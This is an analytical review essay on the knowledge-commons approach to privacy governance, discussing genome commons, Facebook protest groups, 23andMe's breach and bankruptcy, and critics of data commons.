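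Members can also conduct their affairs in public. Nineteenth-century newspaper editors, another member-driven case, quarrelled in print through open letters. They did so more because postal subsidies made newspapers cheap to distribute than out of principle. Journalists' habits changed once the telegraph made private messages cheaper and faster.

### Genome commons

Genome commons are shared collections of genetic data, beginning with those of the Human Genome Project. The data come from people who gave samples and also contain information about their relatives and populations.

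Public funders set many of the rules. Researchers who take public money must contribute what they produce, and anyone who misuses the data can lose membership. The NIH also forbids researchers from identifying individuals from the data. Sanfilippo and colleagues link this prohibition to the growth of studies that match genetic variants to people's traits and illnesses.

Access to sequence data is more firmly guaranteed than use. Under the Bermuda Principles, which participants in the Human Genome Project agreed in 1996, researchers release sequence data promptly to the public. The principles do not guarantee that anyone who can read the data may also use them, and a patent or a repository's own terms can prevent use. Provisions on use therefore vary widely, with some collections open for any purpose and others private.

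Sanfilippo and colleagues found few strategies or work-arounds in the imposed cases, and reason that a rigid structure leaves little room for them. But they mention "numerous examples" of participants who rejected one genome commons for another because they considered the first one's rules illegitimate. The word "imposed" therefore overstates the constraint on people who can take their work elsewhere.

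The legal scholar Geertrui Van Overwalle distinguishes the community that generates the data from the wider community around it, which includes data subjects, users and beneficiaries. The people whose genomes are in the collection have fewer options than researchers, who may be able to choose another repository. Donors cannot easily recall a genome that researchers have already copied.

### How the patterns compare

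Sanfilippo and colleagues draw several contrasts between the three patterns.

| Pattern | Main privacy concerns | Usual form of the rules | Work-arounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-driven | Dissemination | Strategies and norms | Individuals reveal who they are to gain credibility |
| Member-driven | Secondary use, appropriation and unwanted disclosure | A mixture | Subgroups of patients share more than the rules envisage; lawmakers disclose less than the public demands |
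| Imposed | Secondary use and dissemination | Rules with penalties | Few on record |

Collecting information raises less concern in the member-driven cases than in the others. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg suggest that members accept collection because the community needs the information for its work. A disease register, for example, needs medical histories, whereas on Galaxy Zoo information about volunteers is a by-product. The authors also suggest that member-driven communities may tend to form where people need persuading before they will share anything.

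The original studies give this some support. The founders' interviews for Patient Innovation covered thirteen cases in which someone had developed a solution. In two of those cases the developers had not shared it, and they cited a lack of time or the fact that nobody had asked, not privacy.

A less flattering explanation is that people who objected to the collection never joined. Some of the people affected also aren't members. For example, researchers run the biobanks in the sample, and the rules they wrote for one another may not reflect donors' worries about collection.

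The comparison with the imposed cases is also uneven. Sanfilippo and colleagues report that the imposed rules may overlook members' concerns about collection and outsiders' concerns about invasion, both of which critics of these commons emphasise. For the member-driven cases, they rely more on the communities' own rules. If they had given as much weight to critics of biobanks, they might have found more concern about collection in biobanks too.

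"Privacy as Commons" identifies one worry about collection that Solove's taxonomy omits. Solove lists surveillance and interrogation, which suggest a government or a company gathering facts about people from above. In a knowledge commons, the collector may be the group itself or an intermediary that serves it.

### Work-arounds and legitimacy

Sanfilippo and colleagues treat work-arounds as a sign that people contest the legitimacy of the rules. They argue that people who suffer from rules they had no part in making either object openly or work around them. Work-arounds by subgroups may also reflect inequalities within a commons.

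People sometimes evade rules because they doubt their legitimacy, but they also evade rules they consider legitimate. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg observe that work-arounds appear in public-driven communities when a rule is hard to enforce and the benefits of breaking it outweigh the risks. A driver who speeds on an empty road makes the same calculation, and may accept the authority of whoever set the limit.

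Congress fits the argument especially badly. The people who get around transparency demands are the ones with power over the rules, while the public, which has the grievance, has no work-around. "Privacy as Commons" attributes the lack of work-arounds in the genome commons to the rigidity of the rules. If so, that lack can't count as evidence that people accept the rules.

Asking people directly is more reliable. Strandburg and colleagues surveyed the mitochondrial consortium, and nearly all the researchers who replied agreed that it made decisions fairly and transparently, but nearly all also agreed that members should have more say in how it allocated resources. Several interviewees thought the leadership at Columbia University had too much authority. Although these researchers had a grievance about governance, Strandburg and colleagues did not report that any of them evaded rules on patient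 data.

Only twelve researchers answered the survey, however. The study also reports little about how the arrangement looks to the patients whom the information describes, even though fairness was one of its topics. The 22 interviewees included two executives of the patients' foundation, but none was interviewed as a patient.

### How far the evidence goes

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg concede that their study depends on what earlier researchers chose to record, that its sample favours commons that succeeded, and that the original list of questions did not explicitly cover legitimacy. They conclude that failures of legitimacy are probably underrepresented. The bias towards success matters for privacy because a register that collapsed after patients lost confidence in it would be unlikely to appear in the sample. Commons governance may therefore look better at protecting people than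 it is.

The claim that researchers who study knowledge commons "routinely" meet privacy concerns appears in both the article and the 2019 paper *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance*. But Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg included a case in the sample only if it involved flows of personal information. They could therefore expect to find privacy issues in all fourteen cases, and the result can't show how common such issues are among knowledge commons in general.

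A count of the cases that Sanfilippo and colleagues left out would have helped. Frischmann and colleagues published eleven case studies in their 2014 book, and seven of the subjects appear in "Privacy as Commons". The other four are open-source software, entrepreneurship by users of technology, invention in the Canadian military, and roller derby. Sanfilippo and colleagues do not say whether they omitted these because they found no personal information in them or for some other reason. Seven out of eleven would still be a respectable share, but "routinely" is a claim about the whole set of cases, and they report only on the ones they kept.

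The public-driven and imposed patterns rest on only two cases each, and the imposed pattern arguably rests on one. "Privacy as Commons" lists five typical rules of imposed commons and cites genome commons as an example of each. It does not cite the other imposed case, the biomedical data commons, for any of them. For four of the five rules, it also cites a case from a different pattern, such as Galaxy Zoo or the Open Neuroscience Movement.

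Several other cases are hard to place. The Sentinel Initiative, a drug-safety system run by the US Food and Drug Administration, counts as member-driven because the organisations that hold the data keep control of them and send the agency only aggregated results. Yet the authors also write that the agency's power dominates decisions, and they cite Sentinel as an example of a rule requiring contributors to disclose information or lose their funding. Another researcher might reasonably have classified it as imposed. The method section reports no check by a second person, either of these classifications or of the coding of individual rules, so readers cannot tell how many of the classifications a second person would agree with.

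Sanfilippo and colleagues can answer much of this. They intended the re-reading to be "exemplary, rather than representative", to show that the framework can bring out privacy issues in cases that researchers studied for other reasons. They expect new cases to reveal more patterns. They also expect overlap, because several bodies usually govern a resource at once, which Ostrom and her colleagues called polycentricity. In their 2021 chapter, *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance*, they place the patterns on a continuum and acknowledge that even their revised scheme "papers over many grey areas".

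This is a good defence of the demonstration, which needed only a few cases where asking the questions revealed something of interest. It is a weaker defence of the comparisons, because a sample chosen for illustration can suggest, but not establish, that member-driven communities in general worry less about collection.

The reply about overlap is reasonable as a description of how institutions work, but it makes the scheme hard to refute, since a case that doesn't fit one pattern can always be assigned to two. Classifying each rule instead of each community would reduce this problem. In the rare disease network, researchers decide who may see another hospital's data, while the NIH decided that patients must have representatives. An analyst could call the first rule member-driven and the second imposed, without choosing a single label for the network.

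## Later cases and people who have no say over their own data

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg moved some way towards classifying individual rules in their 2021 book, *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons*. Its case studies focus on privacy, unlike the fourteen in the original sample. The concluding chapter, *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance*, uses the new case studies to redefine the three patterns and allows a case to fit more than one, as the rare disease network now does.

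### Voice, exit and imposed rules

The new definitions draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who pointed out that people dissatisfied with an organisation can either complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. In voice-shaped governance (formerly "member-driven"), contributors help make the rules. In exit-shaped governance (formerly "public-driven"), contributors don't help make the rules but can leave, so whoever makes the rules has to keep them reasonably satisfied. Where contributors have neither option, the governance counts as imposed.

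The change of name also cleared up an ambiguity. In Galaxy Zoo anyone can contribute and anyone can use the results, so "public" could refer to either. In the book's chapter on Woebot, a mental health chatbot, any patient who uses the app can add to a pool of health information, but the public can't read it. Woebot's designers use the pool for research and to improve the app. Sanfilippo and colleagues expect exit-shaped pools of personal information to be closed in this way, because an open one would put contributors off.

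They classify Woebot as exit-shaped because patients have other ways to get treatment and the designers have been open about what they do with the data. If insurers required patients to use the chatbot, or rewarded them heavily for using it, its governance would become imposed, even if its rules stayed the same.

Much therefore depends on whether participation is "meaningfully voluntary", by which the authors mean that contributors have real alternatives and understand well enough what will happen to their information. In a footnote they concede that the criterion may be less useful and clear-cut than it seems. Like informed consent, it relies on people's preferences and beliefs, which others can manipulate, for instance by how they present a choice. The authors still keep voice and exit as "a baseline for evaluation".

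Sanfilippo and colleagues call their categories descriptive, but an analyst has to make a value judgment to decide whether an alternative is good enough or whether someone understands enough. For example, two analysts could agree on every fact about Woebot and still disagree about whether its patients are free to leave.

### Information about members and about other people

The book also makes two distinctions. The first is whether a community pools personal information as its main resource, as a biobank does, or generates it as a by-product, as Galaxy Zoo does. The second is whether the people described by the information belong to the community. The table shows how the book classifies some of the voice-shaped cases.

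| | Subjects are members | Subjects are not members |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information is the shared resource | Rare disease network; MIDATA, whose members pool their own health data | Biobanks; universities' research on their own students |
| Personal information is a by-product | Congress; meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids identifying speakers | No cases |

The cases in the right-hand column are more worrying. In the university case, staff largely decide how to use student records, without the students' involvement. Law and professional ethics limit what the staff may do, but Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg acknowledge that giving members a voice guarantees nothing to anyone else. The option to exit has the same limitation, because someone who buys a "smart" home device has chosen to accept its terms, but guests whose information it collects have not.

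The children whose illnesses parents reveal on the Patient Innovation site seem to belong in the bottom right cell, although Sanfilippo and colleagues suggest that it is empty because such cases are rare. Similar cases may arise wherever people talk about their families, and researchers can easily overlook them because the person affected isn't in the conversation.

### Three protest movements on Facebook

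One of the new cases covers three American movements that grew quickly after Donald Trump's election in 2016: the Women's March, the March for Science, and Day Without Immigrants, a one-day protest meant to show how much the economy depends on immigrants. Sanfilippo and Strandburg's *Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism* (2021) examines 21 public Facebook groups that organised demonstrations in early 2017.

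The companion article *Privacy Governing Knowledge in Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism* (Sanfilippo and Strandburg, 2021) describes the methods. The researchers collected 494,911 posts, removed names and profile pictures, and coded the text with the GKC framework, the institutional grammar and Solove's taxonomy. They also conducted 24 interviews, at least one for each group, and posted a survey on the groups' pages.

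Only 4,352 of the posts came from Day Without Immigrants. The survey drew 30 replies, 27 from the March for Science and one from Day Without Immigrants. The study therefore has the least evidence about undocumented immigrants, who had the most to lose because they risked deportation if the authorities identified them.

How people registered may indirectly reflect their caution. In *Participatory Privacy*, Sanfilippo and Strandburg (2021) compared estimated attendance with sign-ups on Facebook, which leave a public record, and on Eventbrite, where people could give a false name and a temporary email address. The percentages below are shares of estimated attendance.

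| Movement | Estimated attendance | Eventbrite sign-ups | Facebook sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March for Science | 206,000 | 172,000 (83%) | 61,500 (30%) |
| Women's March | 1,578,500 | 798,800 (51%) | 402,026 (25%) |
| Day Without Immigrants | 3,940 | 1,278 (32%) | 621 (16%) |

As the authors note, people who rarely use such tools would also register less. Three movements are too few to tell the explanations apart, but Day Without Immigrants organisers often spoke of their fear of the immigration authorities, so privacy is probably part of the reason.

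The groups' rules differed in a similar way. March for Science groups readily shared members' contact details with professional associations. Day Without Immigrants groups avoided most public ties with other organisations to keep names from reaching them. The New York City Women's March invited people to join a new mailing list after the march and then destroyed the original database. One organiser who had worked on both a Women's March and a March for Science explained the difference by saying that people with a history of facing discrimination have less reason than respected scientists to trust those in power.

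The movements also differed in how they handled personal stories. March for Science organisers wanted well-known professors to speak under their own names, while graduate students who feared for their careers worked behind the scenes. Women's March groups mostly relied on their large numbers for protection, though one moderator grew worried about the stories people posted as #MeToo spread.

Organisers rarely wrote their rules down. In 19 of the 21 groups, they named a norm against sharing photographs without permission from everyone pictured. Only nine groups mentioned it in their FAQs, and none stated it clearly on its Facebook page. This is good evidence for studying rules-in-use, but the informality also frustrated some well-meaning participants, whose posts moderators deleted for breaking rules nobody had explained.

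Day Without Immigrants groups also protected people who took no part in the discussion. Moderators would delete a post that revealed a friend's immigration status and reprimand whoever wrote it. In the grammar's terms, the ban on such posts is a rule because breaking it carries a penalty. On one page, a commenter pointed out that if every undocumented student stayed away from school on the same day, the immigration authorities could identify them from their absence. The organisers changed the demonstration to include friends and supporters, which obscured who was undocumented.

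Undocumented immigrants had no formal vote on any of this. Many organisers were friends or relatives with secure legal status, who could appear in public on their behalf. One US-born organiser posted online about plans that an aunt was discussing with other activists, because the aunt wouldn't use social media for it. People who have a say can evidently use it on behalf of others who have none. But these organisers had a much stronger reason to be careful than a company that holds strangers' data, because a mistake could have led to the deportation of someone they loved.

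### Facebook's hold over the groups

Organisers could make rules for one another but not for Facebook. Moderators had deleted 406 of the 4,352 Day Without Immigrants posts, but anyone who downloaded the page data could still get each deleted post's ID number and time. Some replies also remained visible. The researchers could sometimes infer what a deleted post had been about, and immigration officers could presumably have done the same.

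People in all three movements distrusted Facebook's handling of personal information, and some feared that the company helped the immigration authorities. Sanfilippo and Strandburg do not document any such help, and the organiser they quote on the subject admitted not knowing what happened. Groups moved registration to Eventbrite and sensitive conversations to more private channels, including encrypted apps. They kept their Facebook pages because they saw no other way to reach so many people.

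The case falls under all three patterns because people had different relationships to the rules. Active organisers made the rules on stories and photographs, so governance was voice-shaped for them. It was exit-shaped for latecomers, who could accept those rules or go elsewhere. Facebook imposed its own terms on everyone. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg add that a group's own rules can also become imposed. Once one group becomes the centre of a national protest, someone who dislikes its rules has few other places to be heard.

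This makes the revised scheme more accurate than the 2018 version but less useful for comparing whole communities, because almost any community on a commercial platform will show a mixture.

### 23andMe

At the end of the 2021 book, the authors suggested studying commercial DNA testing companies such as 23andMe. They weren't sure that customers understood these companies well enough for the governance to count as exit-shaped, meaning shaped by customers' ability to leave. They also noted that the companies hold a lot of information about people who were never customers.

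23andMe analysed customers' saliva samples, and its optional DNA Relatives feature showed them other customers with similar DNA. In 2023 attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts, and through DNA Relatives they could see profile information on roughly 6.9 million people. In their teaching case *When One Account Exposes Millions*, Yates and Ream (2026) blame the company's design as well as its customers' reused passwords. 23andMe had not required a second form of identification at login, and it let users of the feature see a great deal about one another.

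The genetic testing company 23andMe declared bankruptcy in March 2025, and a judge allowed it to sell its data on more than 15 million customers (Sherman 2025, *Bankrupt Genetic Data*). The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit created by 23andMe's founder and long-time chief executive. In *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, published in *Science*, Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that customers may be relieved that the data did not pass to different leadership. But they warn that existing law doesn't fully protect genetic data and that more such sales will follow.

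In *Privacy Fragility in Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing*, Kotlan, Magoon and Yates (2026) argue that these failures were connected. They use "privacy fragility" to describe how slow responses to a breach, permissions that customers cannot withdraw, and business failure combine to weaken protection. They also found that loose contracts and gaps in regulation let third parties obtain data, often contrary to what the company had told consumers.

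Kotlan and colleagues' paper on 23andMe is not quite the study that the 2021 book called for. It appeared in a conference track that the developers of the GKC framework organised around the framework. *Governing the Digital Commons*, the introduction to the track by Sanfilippo, Frischmann and colleagues, presents 23andMe as an example of governance failure in a digital commons. But Kotlan and colleagues do not mention the framework in their abstract, whereas Kaushik and Sanfilippo say in the abstract of their paper on AI-generated advertising, from the same track, that they used it. The 23andMe paper is therefore better treated as evidence about the company than as an application of the framework.

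People can decline to buy a test, but their ability to exit is limited once they have sent a sample. They can't withdraw every permission they gave or recover data that attackers have copied. Few probably foresaw that a court would let the company sell their records in a bankruptcy. "Privacy as Commons" counts participation as meaningfully voluntary only if customers understand the consequences, and by that definition their participation seems to fall short.

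Bankruptcy also makes exit less effective. In the exit-shaped pattern, operators treat contributors well because they need to attract more of them. A company selling its assets has much less need for new contributors, and it can sell the information it already holds.

A customer's DNA also carries information about parents, siblings and cousins who never took a test. These relatives are in a worse position than customers because they can't withdraw that information, and giving customers a vote would only let customers decide for them. A regulator could require a representative for relatives, much as the NIH did for patients, but members of one family may disagree. One sister may want researchers to study a hereditary disease while another wants nobody to know about it.

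Yates and Ream don't clearly distinguish these relatives from the people whose profiles the attackers saw. They write that the breach exposed millions who had never opted in to DNA Relatives, but by their own account the feature was optional and displayed the profiles of people who used it. Most of the 6.9 million had therefore chosen to take part, even if they were poorly informed. That figure doesn't include untested relatives, who had made no such choice.

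### Critics of data commons

Other scholars doubt that the idea of a commons suits data. Purtova and van Maanen (2023), in *Data as an economic good, data as a commons, and data governance*, reviewed the economic literature and concluded that governing data as an economic good can only lead to more data production, not to the other social goals that its supporters promise. They consider data governance "often a red herring" that distracts from other digital problems. They argue that commons thinking helps people see those problems as parts of an ecology but has important limitations, and they want more attention to the politics of how people frame a problem.

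They criticize the wider literature on data, not "Privacy as Commons" in particular. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg could reply that "commons" names a way of governing, not a kind of resource or a call to share. Sanfilippo and Strandburg acknowledge that some scholars and activists use the word with approval, but state that the GKC framework "takes no normative stance". A community can also use commons governance to reduce the amount of data, as the New York City Women's March did when it destroyed its database.

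The reply works less well against the charge of distraction. An analyst who starts by listing the information a community shares may treat a problem as one of information flow when its cause lies elsewhere. Day Without Immigrants groups needed rules about names because their members feared deportation, and even perfect rules would not have changed immigration policy.

Fia and van Maanen (2025), in *Through thick and thin*, ask what "community" means in proposals for data commons. They use Taylor Dotson's scale, which runs from thin to thick. In a thin community, people deal with one another for limited purposes, often by contract, and can easily leave. In a thick one, they have many ties, help one another without expecting anything back right away, and draw part of their identity from belonging.

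Fia and van Maanen place the GKC framework towards the thin end. On their reading, its typical community is a pool whose members exchange data on agreed terms, can opt in or out, and accept existing property and contract law. They contrast this with Māori efforts to control data about their own people, where leaving is hardly an option. They also warn against "community-washing", in which policy-makers credit a contractual scheme with a solidarity its members don't feel.

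Fia and van Maanen's criticism addresses the framework, though it draws mainly on later work about smart cities and data governance, not on the privacy cases. It is only partly right about those cases. Galaxy Zoo has thin community ties, but Day Without Immigrants relied on family loyalty, and the 2018 sample included archives of indigenous knowledge. Their point about leaving is stronger. Exit protects people only when they can leave without losing much, and those most attached to a community often have the most to lose. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg admit in *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance* that it isn't yet clear what makes exit or voice meaningful in a given context.

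A more basic objection is that personal information differs from the resources Ostrom studied. Sanfilippo and colleagues accept much of this. Personal information is always about someone, people often give it away unintentionally, and it tends to flow through systems whose owners have their own interests. A fishery has no one like the untested cousin, who is among the people the resource describes.

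Replying that a commons is a way of governing doesn't help the cousin, who is outside the community that does the governing. The framework does at least direct researchers to look for such people, and in 2021 the authors added questions about whether community members are also information subjects and whether participants have voice or exit. But identifying people who are left out doesn't give them a say. The authors are right to add that governance may be illegitimate if it neglects information subjects, but a framework that takes no normative stance can't support that judgment by itself.

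Several of the remedies listed in "Privacy as Commons" also come from outside the community, including conditions on funding and more effective regulation. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg expect governments to take more account of information subjects than companies do when they impose rules, though they note that governments have competing interests and can be captured by industries. A law that binds whoever holds the data may be the only protection for someone whose cousin took a DNA test.
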